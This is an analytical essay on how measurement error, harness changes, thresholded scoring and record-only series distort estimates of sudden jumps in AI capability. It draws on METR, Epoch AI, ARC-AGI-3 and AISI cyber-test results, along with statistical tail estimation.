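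Costa also compared seven models that METR had tested on both its old and new task suites. One doubling on the old suite corresponded to 1.21 doublings on the new one, with a 95% interval from 1.02 to 1.39. A filter that joined the suites would need to rescale the old logarithmic values, because a constant shift would not correct the difference in increments. This difference in scale is enough to explain the shorter doubling time since 2024 that METR found on the new suite, but seven models are too few to estimate it precisely. Detecting a 10% difference in scale would take about 31 models with results on both suites.

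*AI Cartography* (Hardy, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) split the variation in the scores of more than 4,000 models on the Open LLM Leaderboard between the benchmark, the model's architecture, how its makers adapted it after training, and the contributor who submitted it. The benchmark accounted for by far the largest share. The contributor accounted for about 9%, more than the architecture or the later adaptation. That 9% combines differences in training skill with differences in documentation and availability, so we can't treat it as pure error.

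Many of the entries were also adaptations of the same few base models, so treating 4,000 such entries as independent would make any trend look far more certain than it is.

The researchers then asked how reliably score rises with model size across these groups. They defined reliability as

(average slope)² / [(average slope)² + variance of the slope between groups]

For raw scores, the reliability of the slope was 0.53, which means that the slope's standard deviation between groups was almost as large as its average. Using item response theory to estimate a general ability, and controlling for the other sources of variation, raised the reliability to 0.97. This is encouraging evidence that a statistical model can recover a stable trend from unstable scores. But the trend is in model size, and the data include thousands of models, whereas a record series over time has perhaps a dozen points.

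### Missing models and mixed product lines

A series of record scores violates another of the filter's assumptions, because it favours lucky scores and leaves out the falls that would expose a false jump. *BRIDGE* (2026), which estimates how long tasks take people from how well models do on them, avoids part of this problem. It estimates each model's ability with item response theory and keeps the best model in every two-month window, which gives a doubling time of about six months. Falls remain visible because every window with a release has a point, but the best model in each window is still lucky on average. A filter that used every tested model would avoid this bias.

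Even a complete series can be misleading if it combines different kinds of model. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two*, a LessWrong post, includes Anthropic's comparison of two of its models with its earlier trend of 13.6 index points a year. Claude Mythos Preview was about 5.8 points above the trend line, or five months ahead of it, while Claude Opus 4.7, released later, was only about 1 point above. The two models belong to different product lines, so the later one can simply be less capable. A filter that treated each release as the successor of the last would classify this pattern as a false jump followed by a reversal. The lag-one correlation is evidence of error only when each model builds on the one before it in the series.

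### Detecting a steeper trend

In a state-space model, an acceleration is a lasting increase in the drift. Researchers have mostly looked for accelerations with a simpler method, fitting two straight lines that meet at a breakpoint and comparing their slopes. Epoch AI's April 2026 analysis included such a curve among its candidates.

Ho and colleagues tested the method on artificial data. A typical setup had 600 models spread over ten years, each tested on a random quarter of 30 benchmarks. Successive models improved by 0.55 units a year until the trend steepened. The method detected a doubling of the rate within two to three months when all models accelerated and the noise was moderate. Raising the noise from half to four times the baseline made detection take 4.1 times as long on average. The size of the acceleration had little effect on detection time.

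The false alarms described in the first section limit what a detection can show. Suppose a forecaster thinks there is a 20% chance that progress has doubled in speed, and the method always detects a real doubling. After a detection, the forecaster's estimate should rise to about 40% at the average false positive rate of 38%, to 64% at the lowest rate (14%), and to only 32% at the highest (54%).

Real data may be harder than the artificial data. Ho and colleagues scattered their models around a fixed trend, with an example standard deviation of 0.05 units, or about five weeks of progress, but didn't include random changes that accumulate. Several above-average gains in a row can look like a steeper trend. If true gains average 2 points per release with a standard deviation of 2, the average of six gains will be at least double that of the previous six about one time in seven, even with no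 measurement error and no change in the underlying rate of progress. Choosing the breakpoint after looking at the data would make false alarms even more common.

On the real data, the method put the breakpoint in April 2024. The rate of progress rose from 0.352 to 0.689 units a year, a factor of 1.95, just under the researchers' threshold of 2. They call the method ad hoc and recommend that future work use time-series analysis and sequential testing.

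METR's time horizons point to a similar date, but how similar depends on a few AI models. One reanalysis fitted two lines to the horizons of record-setting models thousands of times, each time leaving out a random fifth of the models. The median breakpoint was in late April 2024, and half of all breakpoints fell between late February and early May. Hardly any fell after mid-May 2024, but 5% fell at the start of 2023 or earlier. This spread understates the uncertainty because any two fits share most of their data. For a simple average, the spread from this method would be only about half the true standard error.

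A break in April would have come too early for reasoning models to be the whole cause, since OpenAI released o1-preview, its first reasoning model, in September 2024. But the fits use so few releases that they can't rule out a later break. The agreement between METR's data and Ho and colleagues' index is also weaker evidence than it seems, because both include many of the same models.

### A step or a steeper slope?

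A two-line fit can also make a single jump look like an acceleration. Suppose a series gains 2 points per release, but the first release after the breakpoint gains 8 and later releases gain 2 again. The first three scores after the breakpoint are then 8, 10 and 12 points above the score at the breakpoint. If the second line has to start at the breakpoint, its slope when fitted to those three scores will be 2.3 times that of the first line. After ten releases, it will still be 1.4 times as steep, although every release but one gained 2 points.

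To measure progress across its own models, Anthropic fits two lines to its version of Epoch AI's index and divides the later slope by the earlier one. The ratio ranged from 1.86 to 4.3 depending on the breakpoint, according to *Overview*, an online summary of the system card for Claude Mythos Preview. *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, a page of the same summary, reports that most of the benchmarks were easy for Mythos Preview, which made the model's index value less certain.

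In November 2026, METR published an investigation of Anthropic's progress that used more data. It found that the index had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval from 1.5 to 2.8, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that Anthropic had earlier estimated 1.7, and that METR's estimate is higher because it includes models the company hadn't released.

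The direction of that change is evidence against a single step at Mythos Preview, because later models would then have pulled the ratio down, as in the example above. The blogger thezvi makes the same point in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, saying that the public models alone could be read as one step at Mythos but that the internal models rule this out. However, the ratio also depends on the earlier slope, and METR warned that growth from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow. METR also said that the index consists of easily checked tasks and may overstate the real improvement. Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR considered most useful, so outsiders can't refit the lines.

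## Which recent jumps remain when the measurement is checked?

An apparent jump is more likely to be real if the models before and after it were tested in the same harness, if later releases kept the gain, if it still appears when the scores are put on a different scale, and if other tests show it too. Enough public data exist to run these checks on the arrival of reasoning models, the ARC-AGI puzzles and the Epoch Capabilities Index. Jumps on recent tests of hacking skill are harder to judge.

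### The arrival of reasoning models

OpenAI released its first reasoning models, o1-preview and o1-mini, in September 2024. In its April 2026 study, Epoch AI looked for a change in the pace of progress on four measures: its capabilities index, the logarithm of METR's 50% time horizon, an index of maths ability, and an index based on WeirdML, a set of unusual coding tasks. It built the last two by applying item response theory to individual questions. For WeirdML, it first rescaled the scores so that guessing counted as 0% and the best achievable result as 100%.

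Epoch AI then fitted eight curves to each measure, from a single straight line to a hyperbola that reaches infinity at a finite date. One of them, the reasoning split, has two unconnected lines, one for reasoning models and one for all others. A flexible curve can fit the past well and still forecast badly, so Epoch AI judged the curves by their predictions. It fitted each curve to the early data, predicted the later points, added one more observation and repeated. The main criterion was the average prediction error over the next six months.

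The reasoning split predicted best on three of the four measures. Because its two lines don't have to meet, it can separate a step from a steeper slope, which the two-line fits in the previous section could not do. This is how the study found the one-off rise and the trend two to three times as steep described in the first section. Several other curves that bend upwards also predicted well, so the study doesn't establish an exact growth rate.

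In an update with data to September 2026, Epoch AI found that the record rose by 6 points a year among non-reasoning models and by 14 among reasoning models. On the day OpenAI released o1-mini, the line for reasoning models was at 137.3 and the line for non-reasoning models was at 132.6. The estimated step is therefore 4.7 points, or about nine months of progress at the non-reasoning pace.

The individual scores also show a step. Between March 2023 and June 2024 the record rose four times, never by more than 1.2 points. Then o1-mini beat it by 6.6 points, and even the lower end of o1-mini's 90% interval was 3 points above the old record. OpenAI's o1 added another 6 points in December, and by the end of February 2025 DeepSeek and Anthropic had reasoning models that scored higher than o1-mini. A lucky score or a one-off change of harness would not have produced such a large and lasting gain.

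Some of the faster progress may have begun earlier. The record rose by 0.3 points in the year after GPT-4, then by 3.5 points between February and June 2024, a rate of about 11 points a year. This later rise could be why the two-line fits put the break in April 2024. But the estimates for the models that set these records are uncertain by several points, so the rise may be noise.

The cause is also unclear. Epoch AI points out that within a few months developers began using more computation to answer each question, relying more on reinforcement learning (training that rewards successful attempts), and having models write out their reasoning.

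WeirdML showed no acceleration, and a single straight line fitted it best. Models get only five attempts at each of its tasks and no outside tools, and Epoch AI suggests that recent training has not focused on such conditions. Epoch AI also had only about a year of WeirdML data from before reasoning models, which makes a break hard to detect. The three measures that did speed up cover mostly maths and programming, where a computer can check the answer, so developers can train on the result. Reasoning models brought a real jump in those fields, but there is little evidence of one in work that is harder to check.

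### ARC-AGI-2 and the effect of practice

ARC-AGI-2 is a harder version of the ARC-AGI puzzles, in which the test-taker must infer a rule from a few pairs of coloured grids and apply it to a new grid. The best score by a leading model rose from 3.0% in May 2025 to 84.6% in February 2026, a gain of 5.2 logits.

Pass/fail scoring can't explain all of the jump. By the negative-logarithm check, the expected number of fatal mistakes per puzzle fell 21-fold, from 3.5 to 0.17, halving about every two months.

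Practice on similar puzzles is a more serious concern. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the paper in which the ARC Prize Foundation introduced the next version of its test, explains that a developer can have a model generate new puzzles and solve them, check the solutions automatically, and train the model on the results. After millions of such puzzles, the model would find hardly anything new in the private test set. The foundation believes this has happened with ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2, whether or not developers intended it. Its evidence is that Gemini 3 Deep Think correctly used the benchmark's colour code in its reasoning (3 for green and 6 for magenta), although the prompt contained only numbers and never mentioned ARC-AGI.

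This shows that the model had seen ARC-AGI data, but not how many points the practice added. A 2025 competition gives some idea of how much practice can add. The winning team reached 24% with a model of only 4 billion parameters, which it had trained on artificial puzzles and adapted during the test. The foundation still regards the rise on ARC-AGI-2 as a sign of real progress in reasoning. The jump is therefore probably part real and part practice, and we can't separate the two with the public data.

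### How ARC-AGI-3 turns actions into a score

ARC-AGI-3 replaced the puzzles with small games. The player gets no instructions and has to work out the rules and the goal by trying things. Each game has several levels, and the score depends on how many actions the model needs compared with people who are playing for the first time:

level score = (human actions / model actions)²

According to ARC Prize's documentation, a model that completes a level in twice as many actions as the human baseline scores 25% on that level, and one that takes ten times as many scores 1%. A level score can't exceed 115%. On the official leaderboard, testers stop a model after five times as many actions as the human baseline, so the lowest score for a completed level is 4%.

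A game's score is the average of its level scores, weighted by level number. A model that completes only the first four levels of a five-level game can score at most (1 + 2 + 3 + 4)/15, or 67%. The benchmark score is the average of all the game scores.

The rule is nonlinear in two ways. Squaring means that halving the number of actions quadruples a level's score. The order of the levels matters too, because a model can't reach level 5 without passing the first four. Suppose a model has the same chance q of passing each level of a five-level game and plays as efficiently as people do. Its expected score is then

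(q + 2q² + 3q³ + 4q⁴ + 5q⁵) / 15

This is a mixture of the p^L curves from the section on pass/fail scoring. The last column of the table gives the value of q that would produce each score. The scores come from the foundation's launch table, from Alberto, in *OpenAI GPT-5.6*, and from ARC Prize's later tests:

| Model | Score | Gain in points | Gain in logits | Implied chance per level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
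| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.50% | | | 7% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 1.5% | 1.0 | 1.1 | 16% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% | 6.3 | 1.7 | 42% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 30.2% | 22.4 | 1.6 | 70% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 32.5 | 1.4 | 88% |

Each gain is larger than the one before in percentage points, but the four gains are similar in logits, so most of the apparent acceleration comes from the scale. The total gain between March and September 2026 is still very large, at 5.8 logits.

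The logits need some caution because an ARC-AGI-3 score isn't a share of items passed, so its odds have no direct meaning. The lowest scores are also fragile, since a few easy levels can produce them. ARC Prize tests leading models on 55 games. With five levels per game, a score of 0.5% equals about four opening levels played at human efficiency, and the designers made opening levels easy enough that random play sometimes passes them.

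A small rule change also had a large effect at this end of the scale. At launch, according to The Decoder, Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 0.37% and Opus 4.6 scored 0.25%, and the human baseline was the second-best of ten players. ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* describes how the organisation then changed the baseline to the median player and raised the cap on a level's score from 100% to 115%. Opus 4.6 leads the revised table with 0.50%, double its earlier score and a gain of 0.7 logits, although the model had not changed.

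The squaring seems to matter less than the order of the levels. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports an almost binary pattern, in which a leading model usually plays about as efficiently as people do once it understands a game. In its best harness, Astra needed fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels.

### One model, two harnesses

Astra's 62.7% comes from ARC Prize's Standard harness, in which a model carries forward only the notes it chooses to write. On the same day, ARC Prize also published results from a second harness, the Provider Adapter. This one keeps the model's hidden reasoning between actions and condenses long conversations, using features that OpenAI designed for its own models. ARC Prize tested Astra at several levels of reasoning effort:

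| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

At maximum effort, the change of harness accounts for 3.7 logits, almost two-thirds of the total gain since March. The effort setting has a large effect on the score in the Standard harness but very little in the other. Opus 5 would have kept the record if ARC Prize had tested Astra only at low effort in the Standard harness.

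The same problem affects GPT-5.6 Sol. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, the model scored 7.8% in the official harness, which discarded its reasoning after each action. OpenAI reported 38.3% with its own software, which kept the reasoning and summarised older material. That is higher than Opus 5's 30.2%, so the harness may account for the entire step from Sol to Opus 5 in the first table.

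François Chollet, who designed the benchmark, accepts general-purpose settings that any customer can use, as long as testers report them and their cost. He rejects harnesses built for the benchmark itself, which can raise scores on some games without helping on others. In the foundation's early trials, a harness that researchers had built using three of the public games raised Opus 4.6's score from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of one game but left it at 0% on another.

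The gain from Sol to Astra remains when both models use the same test setup. It is 55 points (3.0 logits) in the Standard harness and about 60 points (4.7 logits) with OpenAI's features, although OpenAI ran the earlier of the two tests that used its features. A chart that joined Sol's 7.8% in the Standard harness to Astra's 99.9% with OpenAI's features would show a rise of 92 points, of which about 37 would come from the switch of harness.

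### Why the index didn't jump

The Epoch Capabilities Index stayed on its trend through these months. Epoch AI fitted the trend line to records up to June 2026. For 3 September, the line gives 165.3, with a 90% interval for a new record of 162.0 to 170.8. Astra scored 166 that month. None of the 13 records used in the fit is more than 2.2 points from the line, which is less than two months of progress.

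There are two ways to reconcile this with the rise on ARC-AGI-3. The models may have suddenly improved at a narrow skill, such as learning the rules of an unfamiliar game, which had little effect on an average over many benchmarks. Or their ability may have risen steadily, and scores on this test may increase unusually steeply with ability.

Between Opus 4.6 and Astra, the index rose by 11 points and the ARC-AGI-3 score by 5.8 logits. To fit the logistic formula, the slope would have to be about 0.53 logits per index point, compared with 0.21 for the original ARC-AGI. At that slope, models would go from 10% to 90% in about eight index points, or seven months at the current pace. The slope could plausibly be this steep because each game is a sequence of levels, and a small improvement on each level adds up over the game.

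The trend was also fairly predictable. When Sol scored 7.8% in July, Alberto noted that if the trend continued, ARC-AGI-3 would be saturated by the end of the year. TecStudio's *GPT-6.2 Astra faz 100% no ARC-AGI-3, mas usuários apontam falhas* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra became the first model to score 100% in November, though it doesn't state the harness.

But the same article partly supports the narrow-skill explanation. GPT-6.2 Astra scored 62 on a broad index from the testing company Artificial Analysis, three points below Claude Fable 5.2, and it tied GPT-6 Astra on the company's coding index. A test that measured only general ability with a steep slope should have put Fable 5.2 ahead.

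The steep-slope explanation accounts for more of the evidence. ARC Prize calls Astra a "step-function change", but Astra's 1.4-logit gain over the previous record in the Standard harness was no larger than the two gains before it. The rapid rise on ARC-AGI-3 is real for that kind of game, but it isn't good evidence of a jump in general ability. The index shows no jump since late 2024, although it would probably miss one confined to a single skill.

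### Hacking tests

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tracks how long a hacking task AI models can complete with 80% reliability. In May 2026, AISI reported in *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* that its estimate of the doubling time for this task length had fallen from 8 months in November 2025 to 4.7 months in February 2026. Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then did much better than either trend implied. AISI said it was too early to tell whether these results marked a new pace or an isolated break from the trend.

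The test suite was too easy to answer that question. Its longest task takes an expert 12 hours, and only six tasks take eight hours or more. Mythos Preview solved all six every time. GPT-5.5 always solved five, and it solved the sixth on every attempt when testers removed the token limit. These results therefore don't set a clear upper limit on either model's time horizon.

AISI caps each attempt at 2.5 million tokens to keep results comparable over time. The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find* reports that, in tests by Lyptus Research, GPT-5.3 Codex had a 50% time horizon of 3.1 hours with two million tokens and 10.5 hours with ten million. At the 5.7-month doubling time that Lyptus estimated, the larger budget alone produced a gain equal to ten months of progress. The cap keeps gains from larger budgets out of the series, but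 it also understates what models can do, especially recent ones, which benefit more from large budgets.

AISI's next major result came in December, from a much harder test called Zero Energy, a simulated company network with strong defences and no deliberately planted way in. According to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*, AISI had predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve it. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 attempts and GPT-6 Astra in every run it finished, while GPT-5.6 Sol never did. The result was a surprise, since AISI made its prediction in advance and can't have fitted it to the outcome.

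The size of the advance is harder to judge, because a whole break-in counts as one pass or fail and the published results don't show how close Sol came. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) lists several conditions that made the task easier, including the absence of human defenders and a configuration error that let models reach protected systems from outside. The network was also small and unlike most real ones. These conditions limit what the result implies about real companies, but if both models faced the same network, they don't explain why Astra succeeded and Sol failed.

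An outside evaluator, Irregular, also found an improvement. Its *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* compares Sol and Astra on finding unknown flaws in real software and hardware. Success rose from 14% for Sol to 63% for Astra on easy challenges, from 15% to 30% on medium ones and from 17% to 39% on hard ones. Neither model solved any of the hardest challenges. Sol's scores hardly differed across the first three levels, so the difficulty labels are a poor guide to how hard the challenges were for it.

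The improvement in hacking skill from Sol to Astra is therefore probably real and larger than AISI expected. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities* quotes AISI as seeing "a rapid advance in cyber capability since April 2026". But Zero Energy isn't on the time-horizon scale, so its result can't be compared with the 4.7-month trend.

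## How do measurement errors change the estimated chance of a sudden jump?

Forecasters usually estimate the chance of a sudden jump by fitting a distribution to past score increments and using its tail. Errors in the scores distort that distribution and can make a jump look more or less likely than it is.

Suppose a hypothetical index of AI ability rises along a steady trend. Its yearly gain varies around the trend with a standard deviation of 3 points, called the progress volatility. Developers release one leading model per quarter, and each score has an independent random error with a standard deviation of 1.5 points. A forecaster wants to know the chance that ability will rise at least 9 points more than the trend next year.

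The variance of real progress is 9 per year, or 2.25 per quarter. Each quarterly change in the score also includes the measurement errors of two scores, each with variance 2.25, so its variance is 2.25 + 2 × 2.25 = 6.75 and its standard deviation is 2.6. A forecaster who ignores the errors would multiply this by √4 to annualize it and get 5.2. With a normal distribution, the chance of a year at least 9 points above the trend is then 4.2%. The true volatility of 3 points gives 0.13%, so ignoring the errors makes the jump look about 30 times as likely as it is.

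### Why scaling up goes wrong

In *How predictable is technological progress?* (2015), Farmer and Lafond compared modeling a noisy trend as a random walk with drift, in which shocks accumulate, and as noise around a fixed trend, in which they don't. They studied the costs of 53 technologies and preferred the random walk, which gave more accurate forecasts on average, especially over short periods.

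A benchmark series combines the two. Ability behaves more like the random walk, and measurement error behaves like noise around a fixed trend. If q is the variance of real progress per quarter and r is the error variance of one score, then after n quarters

variance of the change in ability = nq

variance of the change in reported score = nq + 2r

variance from scaling up raw increments = n(q + 2r)

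The last line counts the errors n times, although only the first and last scores affect the total change. Here are the standard deviations for the hypothetical index:

| Period | Ability | Reported score | Raw increments scaled up |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 quarter | 1.5 | 2.6 | 2.6 |
| 1 year | 3.0 | 3.7 | 5.2 |
| 3 years | 5.2 | 5.6 | 9.0 |

Some forecasting questions are about the published score instead of ability. For those, the forecast should count measurement error once, and the chance of a year at least 9 points above the trend is 0.7%. The 4.2% figure is wrong for both kinds of question.

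Banks have long used the same square-root rule to convert daily risk into monthly or annual risk. *Horizon Problems and Extreme Events in Financial Risk Management* (Christoffersen, Diebold and Schuermann, 1998) explains that the rule works only if successive changes are independent and have the same distribution. In the paper's example, where calm and turbulent days cluster, scaling one-day volatility up to 90 days gave the right average volatility but exaggerated its fluctuations. Measurement error distorts the estimate more because it also makes the average too high.

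Real progress could break the rule in the other direction. Farmer and Lafond found signs that successive cost changes are positively correlated, so good years tend to follow good years. If real gains on the hypothetical index had a correlation of 0.3 between neighbouring quarters, the true annual standard deviation would be 3.6 instead of 3.0. That is still far below 5.2, but removing measurement error may not be the only correction a forecaster needs to make.

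### More frequent scores, more apparent volatility

Share prices contain similar errors, for example because buyers and sellers trade at slightly different prices. Zhang, Mykland and Aït-Sahalia showed in *A Tale of Two Time Scales* (2003) that these errors add 2n times their variance to the sum of squared price changes, where n is the number of intervals, so when readings are very frequent the sum mostly measures the error. *Analysis of Realized Volatility in Two Trading Sessions* (2013) found this pattern in shares of the Japanese company Mitsubishi, where measured volatility rose as the interval between readings shrank and seemed to stabilise only at intervals of about 5 to 10 minutes.

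On the hypothetical index, the estimated annual volatility depends on the number of separately scored models per year in the same way:

| Scores per year | Estimated annual volatility | Estimated chance of a year 9 points above trend |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.7 | 0.7% |
| 2 | 4.2 | 1.7% |
| 4 | 5.2 | 4.2% |
| 12 | 7.9 | 13% |

If developers start releasing models monthly instead of quarterly, a forecaster who uses raw increments will conclude that progress has become more volatile and jumps more likely, even if only the release schedule has changed.

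Comparing two intervals also lets us remove the error. The estimated annual variance is 27 from quarterly scores and 13.5 from yearly scores. The quarterly estimate includes the errors of three more pairs of scores, so each pair adds (27 − 13.5)/3 = 4.5. Subtracting one pair's contribution from the yearly estimate leaves the true variance, 9. Zhang and colleagues based their correction on this idea and used every possible starting point, which for quarterly data would mean comparing each January with the next, each April with the next, and so on.

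Reading scores less often wastes data. *How Often to Sample a Continuous-Time Process* (Ait-Sahalia, 2005) found that modeling the error and keeping all the data works better, even if the assumed error distribution is wrong. Wasting data matters more for AI scores than for share prices, because three years of quarterly scores contain only three separate annual changes. If forecasters have repeated runs, half the average squared difference between pairs of runs estimates the error variance r directly.

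### Normal error hides a heavy tail

Error also changes the shape of the distribution. A common measure of how heavy the tails are is excess kurtosis, the average fourth power of the deviations from the mean, measured in standard deviations, minus 3. It is 0 for a normal distribution and 6 for Student's t with five degrees of freedom. If independent, normally distributed error is added to real changes, then

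observed excess kurtosis = true excess kurtosis × (share of variance that is real)²

Normally distributed measurement error adds variance but leaves the fourth cumulant unchanged. Excess kurtosis is the fourth cumulant divided by the squared variance, so the observed value equals the true value times the square of the share of variance that comes from real changes. In the hypothetical quarterly increments, that share is 2.25/6.75, or one third, so a true excess kurtosis of 6 appears as 6/9 = 0.67. A t-distribution with that excess kurtosis has 13 degrees of freedom and is hard to distinguish from a normal distribution.

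Reading the scores once a year doesn't recover the heavy tail. Real progress then accounts for two thirds of the variance in observed changes, but a year's progress is the sum of four quarterly changes, which is closer to normal than each quarterly change. The true annual excess kurtosis is 1.5, and the observed value is 1.5 × 4/9, again 0.67.

Suppose the true quarterly changes follow a t-distribution with five degrees of freedom, and a forecaster fits a normal distribution to the raw increments:

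| Quarterly gain above trend | True chance for ability | Forecaster's estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 7.5 points | 1 in 1,500 | 1 in 510 |
| 9 points | 1 in 3,500 | 1 in 3,800 |
| 15 points | 1 in 40,000 | 1 in 260 million |

The same error makes moderate jumps look too likely and extreme ones look practically impossible. The two mistakes cancel out at about 9 points. A forecaster who assumes the correct heavy tail in advance but estimates the spread from raw increments will instead overestimate the chance of a very large jump. With this t-distribution, that chance grows with the fifth power of the spread, so a spread that is 1.7 times too wide makes the estimate about 16 times too high.

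With enough data, the tail would still be visible. Statisticians often measure it with the Hill estimator, which uses only the largest observations. *On the Impact of Approximation Errors on Extreme Quantile Estimation* (2023) studies how errors in the observations affect this estimator. *Shape without scale* (2026) cites research showing that the estimator keeps its usual large-sample accuracy if the errors are negligible compared with the extreme values. This guarantee can fail when errors depend on the quantity being measured. For example, METR's time horizon estimates are least certain for the best models, where the forecaster needs the most precision.

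### How errors create outliers

Normal errors with the same standard deviation make the tail of the score increments look lighter, but real errors vary in standard deviation, which can make it look heavier. Suppose ability rises by the same amount with every release. Nine out of ten scores have an error with a standard deviation of 1 point, and the tenth, perhaps from a test with few items, has one of 4 points. Each error is normal, but the differences between consecutive scores have an excess kurtosis of 4.9, almost as much as the t-distribution with five degrees of freedom. A forecaster who assumes that all scores are equally precise would conclude that progress is heavy-tailed, even though ability rose steadily.

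A change of harness can have a similar effect through a single increment. To see how much, we can apply the Hill estimator to a series of 20 increments. The sixth-largest is 5 points, and the five above it are 5.5, 6, 6.5, 7.5 and 9. The estimator divides each of the k largest increments by the next one down, u, and averages the logarithms of these ratios:

γ = (1/k) × sum of ln(increment / u)

chance of an increment above x = (k/n) × (x/u)^(−1/γ)

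Here k = 5, u = 5 and n = 20. A larger γ means a heavier tail. Now suppose that a new harness added 6 points to the largest increment, so that it appears as 15 instead of 9. The forecaster can treat it in several ways:

| Treatment of the largest increment | γ | Chance of an increment above 30 points |
|---|---|---|
| Correct value, 9 points | 0.31 | 0.07% |
| Reported value, 15 points | 0.41 | 0.31% |
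| Deleted | 0.24 | 0.01% |
| Counted as "at least 7.5 points" | 0.34 | 0.12% |

One change of harness makes the estimated chance of a 30-point jump more than four times as high. Deleting the suspicious increment is worse in this example, because it lowers the estimate to about a seventh of what the correct increment gives. *Data-adaptive trimming of the Hill estimator and detection of outliers* (2018) warns that contaminated top values can severely bias the estimate, and that ignoring them also biases it. Its trimmed version of the estimator, shown in the last row of the table, uses the fact that the increment was one of the largest but not its exact size.

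Thresholded scoring creates outliers even when the scores contain no error. In the earlier example of 50-step tasks, every release halved the error rate per step. If we start that series two releases earlier, with error rates of 64% and 32%, the first four increments in the pass rate are 0, 0.02, 1.5 and 11.4 points. A forecaster would see at that point three small gains and one much larger one. The next gain, 23.4 points, would look even more surprising, although the error rate again only halved.

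### What ceilings and records remove

Saturation limits the size of the increments a benchmark can record. Once a model scores 90%, the next increment can be at most 10 points, however much the model improves, and after a score of 100% every later increment is zero. The list of increments then contains too many small values and too few large ones, so a distribution fitted to it underestimates the chance of a jump. Dropping saturated benchmarks may also remove the largest jumps, because those are the most likely to take a model straight to the maximum score.

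Record series leave out negative increments, which usually makes the estimated spread of improvements too narrow. But taking the logarithm of each improvement can make the spread too wide, because a model that beats the record by a tiny margin through luck becomes an extreme value. On the Epoch Capabilities Index, recent records improved on the previous one by an average of 2.2 points. GPT-5 Pro's gain of 0.29 is 2.0 natural-log units below that average, while o1's gain of about 6 is only 1.0 above it. The near-tie therefore widens the spread more than one of the largest real gains does. If the forecaster assumes that the logarithms are normally distributed, the extra spread on the low side also raises the estimated chance of a very large improvement.

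### What the study of record improvements found

This matters for the study by Erdil and Sevilla, who fitted exactly such a model. They first developed it on speedrunning, in which players try to finish a video game as fast as possible, because speedruns have much longer record histories than AI benchmarks. Their dataset had 1,731 world records in 25 categories. Their model is

log(log(old record / new record)) = α + β × log(t) + error

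where t is the number of the record. A negative β means that improvements shrink as records accumulate. The "power law" in the paper's title refers to this shrinkage. It doesn't mean that the sizes of the improvements have a power-law tail, and the normally distributed error term in fact implies a lognormal one, which is less heavy.

Erdil and Sevilla let α and β differ by category but assumed that both came from distributions shared by all categories, so the estimates for categories with short histories also drew on data from the others. They fitted the model to the first ten records in every category and predicted the sizes of the later ones. The model's average squared-error measure was only slightly lower than that of a forecast of no improvement (3.20% against 3.33%), but the model did better in almost every case. It also did about as well as a moving average based on much more data.

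For AI benchmarks, Erdil and Sevilla replaced record times with logits and tested their model on the last improvement in each of 254 series. Its error was 16.9%, compared with 24.0% for a forecast of no improvement. A model in which improvements shrink exponentially had an error of 17.3%, too close to tell which model is better. The longest series had only 13 improvements. Erdil and Sevilla call the dataset inadequate for deciding whether improvements shrink exponentially or by a power law, and Epoch AI's *Power Laws in Speedrunning and Machine Learning* also says the study did not find definitive evidence of a power law.

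Improvements on AI benchmarks shrank more slowly than improvements in speedrunning records. The estimated β was −0.57 for AI and −0.93 for speedruns, so the tenth improvement was typically about 27% as large as the first on a benchmark and 12% as large in a speedrun. Erdil and Sevilla interpret this as evidence that the benchmarks were far from their limits.

The estimate that tenfold improvements happen about once in 50 depends on a fitted error variance of 1.16, which gives a chance of 1.6%. If a third of that variance were measurement error, the chance would fall to 0.44%, or about once in 230. Nobody has measured the true share, so this calculation shows only how sensitive the estimate is to measurement error.

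Erdil and Sevilla checked the normal assumption and found that about 2% of the model's predictions were off by a factor of 7.4 or more, as expected. That is about 19 of the 967 improvements in the fit. We would expect only about one to be more than three standard deviations above the prediction, a factor of about 25, so the check provides very little evidence about larger jumps. The model also leaves out what they call trend breaks, in which a speedrun suddenly switches from slow to fast progress. They saw too few of these to test a model of them, so the estimate doesn't include the chance of a lasting acceleration.

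The study does rule out one simple explanation based on luck. If records came from attempts made at a constant rate with no improvement in skill, the time between records would grow by a factor of about 2.7 each time. In the data, the gaps were roughly constant or grew slowly. But more frequent attempts could also keep the gaps short, and AI developers have been releasing models more often.

### What twenty records can say about a tail

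Suppose a series has 20 increments and none of them is a jump. Without assuming any distribution, we can say with 95% confidence only that the chance of a jump per release is below 14%, because 0.86^20 is about 5%. At 14% per release, the chance of at least one jump in the next four releases would be 45%. Any much smaller estimate comes mainly from the forecaster's assumed tail shape.

Twenty increments also provide little evidence about the shape of their distribution. If they come from a heavy-tailed t-distribution with three degrees of freedom, the chance that at least one is more than three standard deviations from the mean is only 24%. For a normal distribution, the chance is 5%. Finding such a value therefore multiplies the odds in favour of the heavy tail by 4.6, or by 2.2 if one series in ten also contains an outlier caused by a change of harness or a faulty test.

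In *Not Sigmoids, Not Exponentials*, the blogger mattrunchey asks whether the sizes of AI advances follow a power law, as earthquake sizes do. He cites the standard guidance of Clauset, Shalizi and Newman that distinguishing a power law from other heavy-tailed distributions takes at least a few hundred events. Combining all benchmarks would provide thousands of records, but he points out that the size of a record depends on how far the benchmark is from its ceiling. Corrections such as converting scores to logits help, but each one adds assumptions.

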